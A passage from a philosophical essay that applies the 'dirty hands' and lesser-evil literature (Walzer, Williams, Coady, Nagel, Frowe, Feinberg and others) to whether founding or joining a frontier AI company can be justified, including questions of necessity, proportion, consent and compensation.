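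Hare thought that feeling guilty was useful all the same. People who feel guilty whenever they break a rule will be slower to break rules and will make fewer mistakes. Walzer replies that if a man becomes convinced that he has done nothing wrong and that his guilt is only useful, he will probably stop feeling it. This is a good objection to Hare's plan for moral education, but it doesn't show that the man is guilty, because a mistaken feeling can be useful too.

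Walzer's example of a firing squad is more persuasive. Some squads load a few rifles with blanks so that no member knows whether he killed anyone. If the execution is just, there is nothing wrong with sparing innocent squad members some pain this way. But suppose that one member believes the victim is innocent and takes part anyway, for some overriding moral reason. If the blanks comfort him, he can't have taken his belief very seriously. His guilt comes from a judgement about what he is doing, so uncertainty about which rifle was loaded should not remove it.

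This still doesn't prove that his judgement is correct, and Nielsen could say he is mistaken. But it is a useful test for an AI researcher who believes her company is doing something wrong and joined it to make things better. If she feels relieved because her own part is small, or because nobody could trace the harm to her, then either she doesn't really believe the project is wrong or she isn't thinking about it.

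### What a justified wrong leaves behind

Defenders of dirty hands usually answer the charge of contradiction with an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams. He argued that when two duties conflict, deciding which to act on doesn't show that the other was never binding. The person still failed to do something she ought to have done, and the moral remainder comes from that failure.

Williams also described a feeling he called agent-regret. A lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident regrets it, but the driver feels something different because he was the one who did it. He may want to do something for the family, and people would think it odd if he recovered as quickly as a passer-by. Williams argued that a person's life includes what he has done as well as what he intended to do. Unlike the leader who ordered torture, however, the driver has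 done nothing wrong.

The political theorist Stephen de Wijze therefore proposed "tragic remorse". In his view, regret is too weak for the leader, who has seriously violated another person. Ordinary remorse would wrongly imply that he had no justification, and agent-regret concerns only his having caused harm. Tragic remorse is what a good person feels after justifiably violating something she values because other people's evil actions or plans made it necessary. It moves her to explain herself to the people concerned and repair the harm as far as she can.

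Eggert does not rest her defence on feelings, because they can be mistaken. She uses the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone turns it towards one person. She grants that turning it is permissible, but the justification is the good of the five, not anything about the one person's rights. He has not given up his right not to be killed or done anything to lose it, so turning the trolley still wrongs him. Whoever turns it may therefore owe him an apology, and victims in such cases may be owed compensation.

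Eggert avoids the contradiction by holding that the act is permissible overall but still contains a wrong that the justification does not erase.

A critic can still avoid her conclusion by defining rights more narrowly. Perhaps people only have a right not to be killed *except when killing them is the only way to save five others*. Turning the trolley would then violate no right and leave nothing to apologise for. Eggert objects that rights would no longer help anyone decide what to do, because people would have to work out what was permissible before they could know what rights anyone had. That seems a serious problem to anyone who thinks rights matter, but a strict consequentialist might readily accept it.

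A person can also owe something without being guilty. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He ought to pay for the furniture, but few people would call him guilty. The victim of torture, though, seems to be owed more than payment, including an admission that the leader *wronged* him. It is hard to see how Nielsen could account for that if the leader simply chose the lesser evil.

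The defenders have probably shown that a justified act can leave a person with duties to those it harmed. Their case that the person also deserves blame is much weaker, and Eggert takes no position on whether people with dirty hands are blameworthy. The claim about duties is enough for the rest of the argument. An AI developer who proves that joining was the lesser evil has answered the charge that it should not have joined, but it may still owe something to the people it put at risk.

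### Glory, suffering or a penalty

Walzer compares three attitudes that a person with dirty hands might take, and he thinks each is partly right. He associates the first with Niccolò Machiavelli, who taught that a ruler must learn "how not to be good". Machiavelli thought that good men must do terrible things to found or reform a republic, as Romulus did when he killed his brother. Walzer denies that Machiavelli thought success made such acts morally good, because then the ruler would have no need to learn how *not* to be good. Success brings the ruler power and glory, and other people overlook his crimes. But Machiavelli does not explain what the ruler should think of himself afterwards or what penalty he should face, and only prudence limits what the ruler does next.

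The sociologist Max Weber describes a political leader who knows that politics involves violence, chooses it anyway, and believes that he has given up his soul to do some good in the world. Walzer admires this self-awareness and wants politicians to have some of it, but he objects that the suffering leader "himself fixes the price he pays". Nobody else can tell how much he suffers, or whether it is enough. Some people who talk about how terribly they suffer in doing their duty are hypocrites, and others enjoy the suffering. A leader who can bear great suffering may also commit many crimes. Walzer wants the rest of the community to have some say in setting the limit.

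Walzer finds his third attitude in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about Russian revolutionaries who kill for their cause and are ready to die for having killed. Their execution completes what they set out to do and ends their guilt. Walzer thinks Camus was extreme but had a sensible idea, which he compares to civil disobedience, where people break a rule because they think they should and then accept a penalty. He prefers this view because people have to look closely at how bad a crime was to imagine a penalty that fits it, though he admits that there is rarely anybody to punish a politician. A later section discusses who could hold AI developers to account.

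Many people in AI sound more like Weber's leader than like Camus's assassins. They say that what they are building frightens them and that they would have preferred the world to move more slowly, and they continue. Amodei and Carlsmith have both written this way, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. But saying that you fear the future is different from admitting that you have wronged someone, and the person who expresses the fear also decides what he should give up because of it. Carlsmith at least took a step towards a sacrifice that others could check, by planning his finances so that he could afford to leave.

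A founder might instead judge the choice by how it turns out. Walzer finds a similar view in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, on which a leader who does something awful is guilty if the good he hoped for never arrives and fully justified if it does. Walzer answers that the victims might forgive the leader when they see the happy result, but "history has no powers of absolution". Outcomes have many causes, including luck. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still been reckless, and if the world survives advanced AI, that will not show that the companies were right to take the risk.

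### One crisis or a whole career

Walzer's examples make dirty hands look like something that happens to decent people in terrible situations. Tony Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, doubts that it happens very often. A prime minister who gives a post to a competent coalition partner instead of a more qualified friend may regret it, but has done nothing immoral. Punishing a child can also be regrettable without being wrong. Nick (2019), in a thesis on dirty hands in democracies, describes them as conflicts between core moral values and commitments, which would also exclude many routine political compromises.

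By 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer had narrowed his view and held that dirty hands were permissible only when a community's survival was at stake. The deal with the ward boss would no longer qualify. Preventing human extinction clearly would, if the danger were real and joining reduced it. The theory therefore fits the founders' fears better than it fits ordinary politics, but it doesn't help justify the smaller wrongs they commit along the way, such as breaking a promise to get ahead of a rival.

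Coady suspects that the idea of dirty hands appeals to people partly because they miss the seriousness of absolute rules, which they no longer believe in. Someone who thinks that a strong duty gives way once the stakes are high enough can simply say that breaking it is then not wrong. This is a fair warning against using the language of guilt for its drama, but it does not answer Eggert, whose argument depends on the claims of the person harmed and not on how solemn the rule feels.

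Coady's most important doubt is that philosophers describe a leader with two options and little time, as though nobody could have changed the situation. He says that anyone who pleads necessity should be trying to change the conditions that created it, so that the same choice doesn't come up again. Otherwise the plea "should ring hollow". On Coady's view, an AI company that says it must race because others are racing has a duty to help end the race. Amodei's 2026 proposals for common limits count in his favour on this test, though Anthropic had by then been competing for years.

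Tillyris (2015), in *'Learning how not to be good'*, has a different complaint, that the standard account is "static". It treats the conflict between morality and politics as a brief interruption, after which the politician accepts a penalty and becomes innocent again. Tillyris asks what happens to Walzer's candidate after he wins. The candidate must decide whether to hand over the school contracts, and whether to make a similar deal at the next election. The first deal changed him a great deal because it ended a clean record. Each further deal changes him less, while he has more to lose by refusing because he now holds office.

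Confessing could also end his career, so he will have to hide what he did. Walzer treated Britain's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, who led the bombing of German cities in the Second World War, as a way of acknowledging guilt. Tillyris points out that the government had publicly denied deliberately killing civilians. He thinks Harris, who defended the bombing openly, made a convenient scapegoat.

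In a later paper, *Dirty Hands and Suffering* (2019), Tillyris argues that a good politician needn't suffer at all, because someone who agonizes over every compromise will tend either to grow indifferent or to leave politics. Tillyris mentions Tim Farron, who said he felt torn between his Christian faith and his position when he resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017. Sartre's Hoerderer, by contrast, lies when he must and is calm about it, though he knows what he sacrifices by lying. Williams, however, thought reluctance was useful because politicians who dislike doing wrong when it is necessary are the most likely to refuse when it isn't.

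Tillyris is convincing about how people change, but less convincing if he means that the wrong becomes less serious as well. The candidate may feel less anguish after his tenth corrupt deal than after his first, but the tenth builder to lose a contract unfairly has lost as much as the first. A person can do without the anguish and still keep an accurate record of who was harmed.

His point about rising costs applies well to AI companies. A new laboratory has few investors, customers or staff to disappoint, so it can easily promise caution. As it grows, the promise becomes harder to keep, and each retreat looks small compared with the last. Anthropic's path from holding back its first model to dropping its promise to pause unilaterally fits this pattern, even if some of its reasons were good. Somebody deciding whether to found or join such a company should ask whether the whole likely series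 of decisions would be justified, not just the first step.

### Founders without a mandate

Walzer's theory is about politicians, and he still described dirty hands as a problem for them when he returned to it in 2023. In the original paper, he argues that the problem is sharpest for politicians because they claim to act on our behalf while also serving themselves, they rule over us, and they use violence. The founder of an AI company is unelected and does not command an army or tax anyone.

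Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, thinks that Walzer overrated the difference between politics and the rest of life. People outside politics also act on behalf of others, and they too can be vain and dangerous. He argues that dirty hands are a general feature of moral life, and that the person who turns Eggert's trolley can wrong the man on the track without holding political office. If Zaibert is right, a founder can have a moral remainder too.

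It is less obvious what wrong the founder has committed, but the best candidate is exposing people to a risk of death without their agreement. Walzer says that a politician takes chances for our greater good that put some of us in danger, and that politics "is his adventure. It is not always ours." The same is true of a company building something its own leaders think could kill everyone.

But the comparison with the trolley is imperfect, because the man on the side track would have lived if nobody had touched the switch. If a careful founder does lower the danger, everyone is safer than they would have been without her. She then looks more like a doctor who gives a risky treatment to an unconscious patient than like someone who sacrifices one person for five. The patient has not agreed to the treatment, but it is in his interest. Unlike the patient, though, the people at risk from AI are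 awake, and the founder could support laws that gave them a say. On this view, if her premises are true, she mostly owes people honesty and a share in the decision. She owes much more to anyone her company harms so that others can benefit, since that person is in the position of the man on the track.

The lack of a mandate matters most to the claim that the founder *had* to act. Walzer's leader holds an office that makes him responsible for the people in those apartment buildings, and Walzer's candidate has made a commitment to his supporters to try to win. A founder has no such duty to the public until she gives herself one, so the most she can usually claim is that founding the company was permissible. Nor does it help to appeal to a chief executive's duty to compete hard. Coady notes that special duties of this kind get their authority from general morality and normally give way to it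 in an emergency. He cites a California case in which a court held that a counsellor whose client planned to kill a young woman should have warned her or her family, despite his duty of confidentiality.

Some philosophers, including David Archard, hold that democratic citizens authorise their leaders to get their hands dirty and so share responsibility for what the leaders do. Coady doubts that citizens authorise anything so broad. Hiring a debt collector does not give him permission to torture the debtor, even if nothing else will recover the money. If Coady is right, the founder and the elected leader are in a similar position when they do something gravely wrong, because neither can claim that the public agreed to it, though only the leader has to face the voters again. If Archard is right, the founder is worse off, because the public outside her company shares none of her responsibility.

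A founder who becomes a billionaire may still have dirty hands, although Eggert says that people with dirty hands do not act for personal gain. Walzer's politician can't serve the public without serving himself, because success brings him power and glory. Making money from a justified act does not make it unjustified, but it does make the founder's sincerity harder to judge. Walzer treated the leader's readiness to bear guilt as evidence of his character, and that evidence is weak when the act also made the leader rich. The candidate worries that he might want the office more than the good it would do, and founders ought to have the same worry. A later section covers whether they can answer it fairly.

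Necessity applies only partly to an AI founder's case. Walzer's leader had no responsibility for the war and had always opposed it, and de Wijze's tragic remorse is for people forced to act by the evil of others. An AI founder can say something similar about rivals who were already there when she began, but less easily about those who sped up because of her.

Walzer also thinks that people outside politics probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. Zaibert disagrees that this is simply a right. He says that people with no good reason to take such a position have something like a duty to stay out of it, and that if taking it is the best way to prevent greater harm, they can't excuse themselves by claiming a right to clean hands. His main example is Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Nazis put in charge of the Jewish ghetto in Łódź. Rumkowski helped to deport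 some of its people in the hope of saving others, and historians still disagree about whether he was a collaborator or a hero. Unlike a founder, though, he was a prisoner and could not leave for another job. For founders, Zaibert's argument depends on whether taking the position really is the best way to prevent greater harm. If it is, staying out may itself be open to criticism, but if it isn't, a founder who takes the position has simply done something wrong and does not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense.

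The closest comparison for an employee may be a soldier. The philosopher Victor Tadros has argued that it can be right to take part in a war one knows to be unjust in order to make the army fight with more restraint. Coady finds it hard to believe that one recruit could do enough good to make up for what the army would make him do. He is more sympathetic to a conscript who tries to limit the harm once he is there. An AI researcher has more influence than a recruit and can resign without facing a court martial, which weakens Coady's objection in her case. But because she can resign, she cannot plead, as a conscript could, that she had no choice about staying.

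## When does preventing a greater evil justify doing a lesser one?

Walzer assumed that his leader was right on balance to order the torture, and asked what the leader should think of himself afterwards. This leaves open how much good an act must do to justify breaking a serious moral rule. Strict consequentialists think any surplus of good is enough. Deontologists disagree because they believe in constraints, which are rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would produce more good. According to *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011), Catholic theologians have traditionally held that nobody may ever intentionally kill an innocent person, while other deontologists think a constraint can give way if breaking it is the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

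Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold only until enough is at stake. A threshold deontologist might say that killing one innocent person to save two others, or even ten, is wrong, but that killing one to save a million is permissible. She could also think that companies normally have no right to endanger the public but may do so to prevent something much worse. Premise 6 of the argument for joining, that reducing harm in this way is permissible, is a claim of this kind.

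### How much has to be at stake

Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, came close to threshold deontology while criticising how the United States was fighting in Vietnam. He thought people should keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them was "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Even then, he wrote, the act "does not become all right".

If the danger is human extinction, AI developers can easily show that it is grave, but not that it is certain. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent leaves a good chance that the catastrophe would never happen, and nobody knows with much confidence whether a particular company makes it less likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry Shue, a strong opponent of torture, once allowed that it might be permissible in extreme cases. He later called this exception a resort to "dreamland", because stories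 about ticking bombs distract people from how they have to make moral judgements in the real world. The AI case has the same weakness whenever its defenders imagine a careful company and a reckless rival and stipulate what each will do.

But training a dangerous model is not murder. Nagel's absolute prohibitions cover what people deliberately do to others, not what merely happens to others as a result. A doctor who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients has not killed the other. Nagel was wary of stretching this distinction. When American forces bombed villages where they suspected guerrillas were hiding, their government called the civilian deaths a regrettable side effect. Nagel answered that people who bomb a village slaughter the civilians in it.

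An AI company is further from murder than those pilots were, because it neither aims at the deaths it fears nor knows that its work will cause them. It does expose people to danger. The constraint against that is weaker than the one against killing, and people break it in a small way whenever they drive, so less should be needed to override it.

It is hard to say how much smaller the lesser evil must be. Critics complain that threshold deontologists never explain where the threshold is. If killing one person to save one other is wrong and killing one to save 400 is right, some number in between must make the difference, and any particular number looks arbitrary. A defender can reply that nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night, though midnight is plainly night. That reply is reasonable for extreme cases, but it doesn't help much with a company that might lower the danger by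 a point or two, because such cases fall where the boundary is most blurred.

### A permission or a duty

Most deontologists think a bystander may turn the trolley in Eggert's example, but doesn't have to. Frowe (2018) argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* that the bystander ordinarily must turn it. She treats such cases as rescues. People have a duty to rescue others unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from them or violate somebody's rights. When neither exception applies, she thinks they must carry out the rescue even if it harms innocent people.

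If Frowe is right, the argument for joining leads to a stronger conclusion than most of its defenders want. A researcher who accepted its factual premises would be required to join, since she could hardly object that taking a well-paid job was too great a sacrifice. A colleague in the same position who stayed out would be doing wrong.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, reply that moral reasons can balance roughly without balancing exactly. Someone torn between careers in corporate law and philosophy will probably still be torn if the law firm offers slightly more money. But if she is choosing between two otherwise identical law firms, a slightly higher salary at one settles the choice. They think choosing between saving lives and respecting a right is more like choosing between law and philosophy.

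On their illustrative figures, turning the trolley is wrong if it saves one life, optional if it saves between three and 18, and required if it saves 100. Pushing a man in front of the trolley violates a stricter right because it uses him as a means of stopping it, so pushing him would perhaps have to save 100 lives to be permissible and 500 to be required. The range of numbers at which a person may either act or refuse is wider when the right is stricter.

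This seems closer than Frowe's view to how people judge such choices. It also means that if two researchers agreed on all the facts about an AI company, one could join and the other decline without either doing wrong. But the range has an upper limit. If joining would plainly make extinction much less likely, the one who declined would need some other reason, such as the refusal on principle that the next section discusses.

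### Infringing a right and violating it

Under Frowe's exception, nobody has to carry out a rescue that violates someone's rights, so it matters whether joining a dangerous project violates anyone's rights. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, uses the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. A person *infringes* a right by doing what the right, taken alone, forbids, and *violates* it only if doing so is also wrong or unjust. A person can therefore infringe a right with complete justification.

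In Feinberg's example, a hiker burns a stranger's furniture to survive a blizzard. Feinberg argues that the hiker then owes the owner compensation. If the owner's right had lapsed during the storm, the hiker might give him something out of sympathy, but he would not *owe* him anything. So the owner must have kept his right, and the hiker must have justifiably infringed it rather than violated it.

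Another of Feinberg's examples, also taken from Thomson, makes it less convincing to say that the hiker owes the money simply because he benefited, whether or not he infringed a right. A wicked man drives a tank with a child tied to the front at someone who can survive only by blowing up the tank. Feinberg thinks the survivor owes nothing to the driver's heirs but has a strong obligation to make amends to the child's parents. The survivor benefits from both deaths, so the difference seems to be that the child, unlike the driver, kept her right not to be killed.

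Some philosophers would expect less of the survivor. According to Coady (2018, *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*), W. D. Ross thought that a person who rightly set aside one duty for a weightier one might feel "compunction", though not shame or repentance, and might also have to make up for it somehow. Ross could therefore agree with Feinberg about paying for the furniture without accepting that anybody has dirty hands.

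Like the hiker, a careful AI company might be justified in endangering people and still owe them something. But the hiker can find the owner after the storm and pay him. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay or be paid, so the company has to give people whatever it owes them for that risk in advance. It could compensate people for lesser harms afterward, such as when a criminal uses its model to empty someone's bank account, and having made the world safer overall would be no reason to refuse.

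### What a lesser-evil plea has to show

Writers on war, self-defence and criminal law differ over the details, but they tend to ask for these things:

- **Necessity:** the greater evil will probably happen unless somebody does the lesser one.
- **Proportion:** the evil prevented is much greater than the evil done.
- **Reasonable prospect of success:** the act has a fair chance of preventing the greater evil.
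- **No better alternative:** nothing less harmful would work as well.
- **No responsibility for the emergency:** the person did not create the situation that forces the choice.

A lesser evil can stop being necessary. Walzer defended the early British bombing of German cities as a response to a supreme emergency, but Coady points out that a German invasion became unlikely once the Royal Air Force won the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940. The emergency may therefore justify very little of the bombing. Likewise, a company that was right to enter the AI race could lose its justification if its rivals became willing to slow down, so it should keep checking whether they are. Now that the heads of several frontier companies have called for a slower pace, a company that still claims that racing is necessary should be able to say what it offered the others and how they answered.

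To judge proportion, a company has to compare the danger it removes with the danger it adds. Developers can easily get this wrong by comparing the harm their company does with the whole catastrophe, since almost any harm looks small next to human extinction. If the company lowers the chance of extinction by only one percentage point, it can count only that point in its favour. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Adding a point of risk is as bad as removing one is good, so the size of the stakes does not itself favour joining.

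What counts as success depends on who is joining. A safety researcher succeeds if she finds a method that works and her company uses it. She can partly judge whether it will from how it has treated earlier research. A founder hoping to change the industry needs her rivals to adopt her precautions, including the expensive ones. She has less control over whether they do, and it will take her longer to find out. In either case, her sincere intention to steer the project is not evidence that others will let her.

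Walzer's remarks about terrorism help in applying the requirement that there be no better alternative. He complained that when terrorists call their violence a last resort, it is only "ideologically last", because they have not actually tried a series of other things first. It is fair to ask whether AI founders tried alternatives, too. In his 2015 emails to Musk, Altman did not discuss trying anything else before founding a laboratory.

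The alternatives also include more cautious versions of the same company. Even if founding a laboratory was better than staying out, a smaller or slower laboratory might have done as much good with less danger. Anthropic recognised this when it held back the first Claude. The company has to meet this condition again each time it trains a more capable model, because it could always train a less capable one instead.

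### People who helped to create the emergency

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a pattern for state legislatures, includes a "choice of evils" defence in section 3.02 for people who break the law to prevent something worse. According to the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), a person's conduct is justified if he believes it necessary to avoid harm to himself or another, the harm he avoids is greater than the harm the law aims to prevent, and the legislature has not plainly intended to exclude the defence. The judge or jury, not the person who acted, decides which harm is the lesser, whereas nobody outside an AI company currently has the job of deciding this about the company's conduct.

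The section also limits the defence for people who are partly responsible for their predicament. The rule, quoted in *Justification*, an encyclopedia entry on the necessity defence, is that someone who was reckless or negligent in bringing the situation about, or in judging that his act was necessary, loses the defence against any charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict him.

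Suppose a man driving recklessly down a mountain road comes round a bend towards five children and swerves to avoid them, killing a cyclist. He can still use the lesser-evil defence against a murder charge that requires intent or knowledge, but not against a manslaughter charge, for which recklessness is enough. The Code doesn't imply that he was wrong to swerve. He was right to, but he is still answerable for the reckless driving that made it necessary.

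This is a good model for an AI founder. If she helped to start a race and now stays in it to make it safer, she may be right to stay but still answerable for helping to start it. It doesn't follow that every founder is to blame, though. Under the Code, a reckless person consciously ignores a substantial and *unjustifiable* risk, so a founder who was justified in starting her company was not reckless.

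Each company therefore has to justify its own founding. This is harder for DeepMind's founders, who had few competitors to cite as a reason for starting, than for Anthropic's, who entered a race already under way. But some of Anthropic's founders had helped speed up that race while at OpenAI.

A founder who starts a dangerous project because she wrongly believes it necessary may be excusable or negligent, depending on how carefully she checked. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* compares a driver who turns his trolley after miscounting the people on the other track in poor light with a driver whose controls fail because he missed an obstruction during a required inspection. The miscount is excusable, but the poor inspection is negligent. A founder who investigated her rivals carefully but misjudged them is like the first driver. One who never checked whether they would agree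 to slow down is more like the second.

Nagel describes a similar predicament in private life. Someone who becomes engaged to two people must break a promise to at least one of them, and confessing everything doesn't clear him, because he had to do something wrong to get into that position. A company could trap itself the same way by promising the public that it will stop if the danger grows too great, while promising investors returns that depend on carrying on.

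The law offers only limited support for the plea of necessity. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states have refused to enact a general version of the defence, and that the states that have one restrict it heavily. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* follows the Code closely but requires the harm to be "imminent". Maine's *Competing harms* covers only imminent physical harm. Altman could not have met that requirement in 2015. Amodei's 2026 warning about swarms of AI agents came closer to meeting it, but by then his company had been competing for five years.

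Even a successful defence may leave the moral question open. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* says that someone facing such a choice would remain in a "personal moral quandary", and claims only that the threat of punishment is unneeded.

### When the greater evil is somebody else's choice

The hiker was escaping from a storm, whereas AI developers say they are protecting people from what other developers will choose to do. For a consequentialist this difference doesn't matter, because the deaths would be just as bad. Deontologists usually think it does. Nagel says that an absolutist must avoid murder at all costs, but need not prevent it at all costs. Otherwise anybody could justify one murder by saying it would prevent two that somebody else was planning.

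A threshold deontologist can draw a milder conclusion, that people need a stronger reason to do something normally forbidden when the evil they hope to prevent would be mainly someone else's doing. Other people's plans still matter. A bank has to expect robbers, and a company deciding how fast to build AI has to consider what its competitors will do.

People also differ from storms because they can change their minds. A founder can negotiate with her rivals, report them to regulators or campaign for laws that bind them, so she has to show more before she can call her own project necessary. A new AI company may make its rivals hurry, whereas the blizzard didn't get worse when the hiker found a cabin.

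Nagel adds that people should direct hostility at its proper object. He imagines a candidate who is sure that his opponent is a dangerous demagogue. The candidate could blackmail the opponent over his wife's alcoholism, or flatten his supporters' tyres on election day. These methods are wrong partly because they attack vulnerable targets unrelated to what makes the opponent dangerous. An AI founder who fears a reckless competitor and responds by building a system that may endanger the public is in a somewhat similar position. The comparison is limited, because she isn't hostile to the public and hopes to protect it. But it gives her a reason to prefer acting against the competitor directly when that is about as likely to work.

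### When the people at risk are the people protected

Suppose the six people in the trolley case are workers who draw lots each morning to send five of them to the main track and one to the side track. Before the draw, each worker has a five in six chance of dying if the person at the switch will let the trolley run on, and a one in six chance if she will turn it. All six therefore have a reason to want her to turn it, including the one who later ends up on the side track.

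*Trolley problem and aggression* attributes a principle of this kind to the philosopher Pincione, who thinks turning the trolley is permissible partly because, beforehand, it gives each threatened person the best chance of survival. He compares a government to a bystander facing a problem it did not create, so even this argument works best for people who did not create the emergency.

Contractualists, who think an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about how to judge risky acts. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that T. M. Scanlon originally took an *ex post* view, which compares how outcomes would foreseeably turn out for different people. The *ex ante* view is based on each person's prospects before anybody knows the outcome. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, which lets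 a contractualist approve a risky policy that is a good bet for each person, without adding up small gains to many people to outweigh a large loss to one.

This greatly strengthens the argument for joining. If a careful company lowers the chance of extinction, it lowers everyone's chance of dying that way, including the founder's, and she sacrifices nobody for anyone else's benefit. That is a reason to accept a much smaller margin of benefit over harm than people demand when an act harms one group to benefit another.

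Someone who takes the ex post view could object that the company still adds some danger of its own, because its model might kill people who would have lived if it had never existed. But a few surgery patients also die who would have lived without the operation, and the operation can still be a good bet for each of them.

However, a good bet doesn't always justify a policy. Suppose hospitals chose healthy people by lottery and killed them for their organs, saving five patients each time. Everybody's chance of a long life might rise, yet most people would think the policy monstrous, because somebody has to seize a particular person and kill him for his body. An AI company doesn't select anyone to die, so this objection is weaker against the same-victims argument than against the organ lottery.

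Nagel's idea that people should be able to justify their actions *to the victim* supports the same conclusion. A rescuer can tell someone on a sinking ship, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others," but a torturer can't sincerely say anything like that to a prisoner about pulling out his fingernails. The founder could say, "I am exposing you to this danger because otherwise you would face a greater one." If true, this is a better justification than the rescuer's, because the person hearing it benefits.

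He might still answer that she never asked him, even though he could have replied, unlike an unconscious patient. Even if the same-victims argument shows that joining is good for people, it doesn't show that the company had the authority to take the risk on their behalf.

The founder can reply that eight billion people will never agree unanimously, so requiring them to would give everyone a veto, and that her rivals haven't asked anybody either. Both points are true, but people can make collective decisions about dangerous technologies through governments. She compares a world that includes her company with a world of reckless companies, whereas the public might prefer to restrain all of them. The objection about consent is therefore much stronger against a company that lobbies to deny the public that choice than against one that supports offering it.

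The other difficulty is that the project may not reduce the danger for everyone. Suppose a new company makes AI safer but also brings it forward by three years. A 90-year-old woman who would probably have died before the dangerous systems arrived may now live to face them. Someone living under a dictatorship might gain little from a lower chance of runaway AI if the same technology makes his government harder to overthrow. Frick calls a choice "competitive at the ex ante stage" when it improves some people's prospects but worsens others'. The founder is then worsening some people's prospects to benefit others, so the requirement of a large margin applies again.

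She may also owe something to the people who are harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists need a principle of compensation if they allow socially useful activities that put others at risk, and that the ex ante view often can't supply one. If a risk was a good bet for everyone, nobody had a reasonable complaint when the company took it, so it is hard to explain why the unlucky should receive anything afterwards. Feinberg's view handles this better, because people can keep their claim against being harmed even when somebody had an excellent reason to endanger them.

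### Getting out of a wrong and going into one

Coady uses the term "extrication" for what people may do while trying to leave a wrongful situation. His main example in the encyclopedia is a politician who inherits an unjust war. Withdrawing at once might abandon innocent people to danger or be politically impossible, so she may have to continue the war for a while to end it properly. Coady's demand that people change the conditions behind such a choice would here mean, for instance, removing belligerent officials and reconsidering alliances. He had earlier applied the idea to nuclear deterrence, where a government that came to think its threats immoral might do better to dismantle its weapons in stages.

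None of this would permit her to *start* an unjust war, even if she promised to fight it humanely and leave it soon. Coady discusses a related point about spying by the philosopher Cécile Fabre. A state planning an unjust attack has no right to spy on its victim to further the attack. But it may be justified in spying, and even obliged to, if that could reveal that an intended target is civilian. Fabre calls this a "second best" justification, and thinks a moral taint remains because the state shouldn't be planning the attack at all.

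A company's safety tests can be second best in the same sense. If a company is going to train a dangerous model, it ought to test the model, and a company that tests carefully behaves better than one that doesn't. But this doesn't show that it should have trained the model.

Suppose the head of an AI company came to believe she should never have founded it. She wouldn't have to close it immediately, because a sudden closure might send its staff to less careful rivals or leave nobody protecting its models from theft. She could keep it running while she secured the models and tried to negotiate common limits with other developers. But she could not use the goal of getting out to justify expanding indefinitely. She would have to say what being out of the race would look like and how each step brought it closer.

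Amodei's proposals for shared limits would fit such a plan, but he isn't making this plea, because he thinks Anthropic was right to enter the race. He has to defend that decision by the stricter standard that applies to people entering. Anyone who founds a new frontier laboratory now has to defend doing so by the same standard, since they have no existing involvement to get out of.

A newcomer could answer that humanity is already in the race and that she is entering it to help everybody leave. People sometimes enter a wrongful situation for that reason, as Walzer's politician did to end the colonial war. But winning the election let him negotiate for his whole side, while founding a laboratory gives her control of one more competitor. She therefore needs some reason to think that the others would follow her out.

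## What is the case for refusing to take part?

Some people would refuse to join a dangerous project even if joining would do a lot of good, because they think certain work is wrong for them to do even if someone else would do it instead. The standard example comes from *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone's welfare, and Bernard Williams argues against it.

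### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health limits the jobs he could do, and his wife's job supports the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. The older man admits that this is partly why he made the offer. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

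George's case is close to the argument for joining an AI company, but it requires no difficult forecasts because George knows what will happen if he declines. The older chemist wants him there because he would be less eager than the man who would otherwise take the job, and few people would want a career whose main value was their lack of enthusiasm. A safety researcher, by contrast, hopes to lower the danger by doing her job well.

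In Williams's other example, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America and comes across soldiers about to shoot 20 people, whom they have picked at random to discourage protests. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one of them. If he does, the other 19 will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all 20. Jim has no chance of overpowering anybody, and the prisoners and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

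A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would think both answers obvious. Williams thinks the answer is wrong in George's case. He supposes the answer in Jim's case is probably right, though not obviously, and that nobody could find this out by asking only a utilitarian's questions. He doesn't claim to have a general solution to such dilemmas, or a rule that people should always refuse work they object to. He also admits that invented examples arbitrarily limit people's options, especially in George's case, since in real life George might find something else to do.

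### Whose plans decide what George does

Williams starts from the idea that a person has a special responsibility for his own acts that he doesn't have for anybody else's. Utilitarians leave this out and accept what Williams calls negative responsibility, which means that if I know something worse will happen unless I act, and I choose not to act, I am responsible for the worse thing, whether or not it is somebody else's deliberate act.

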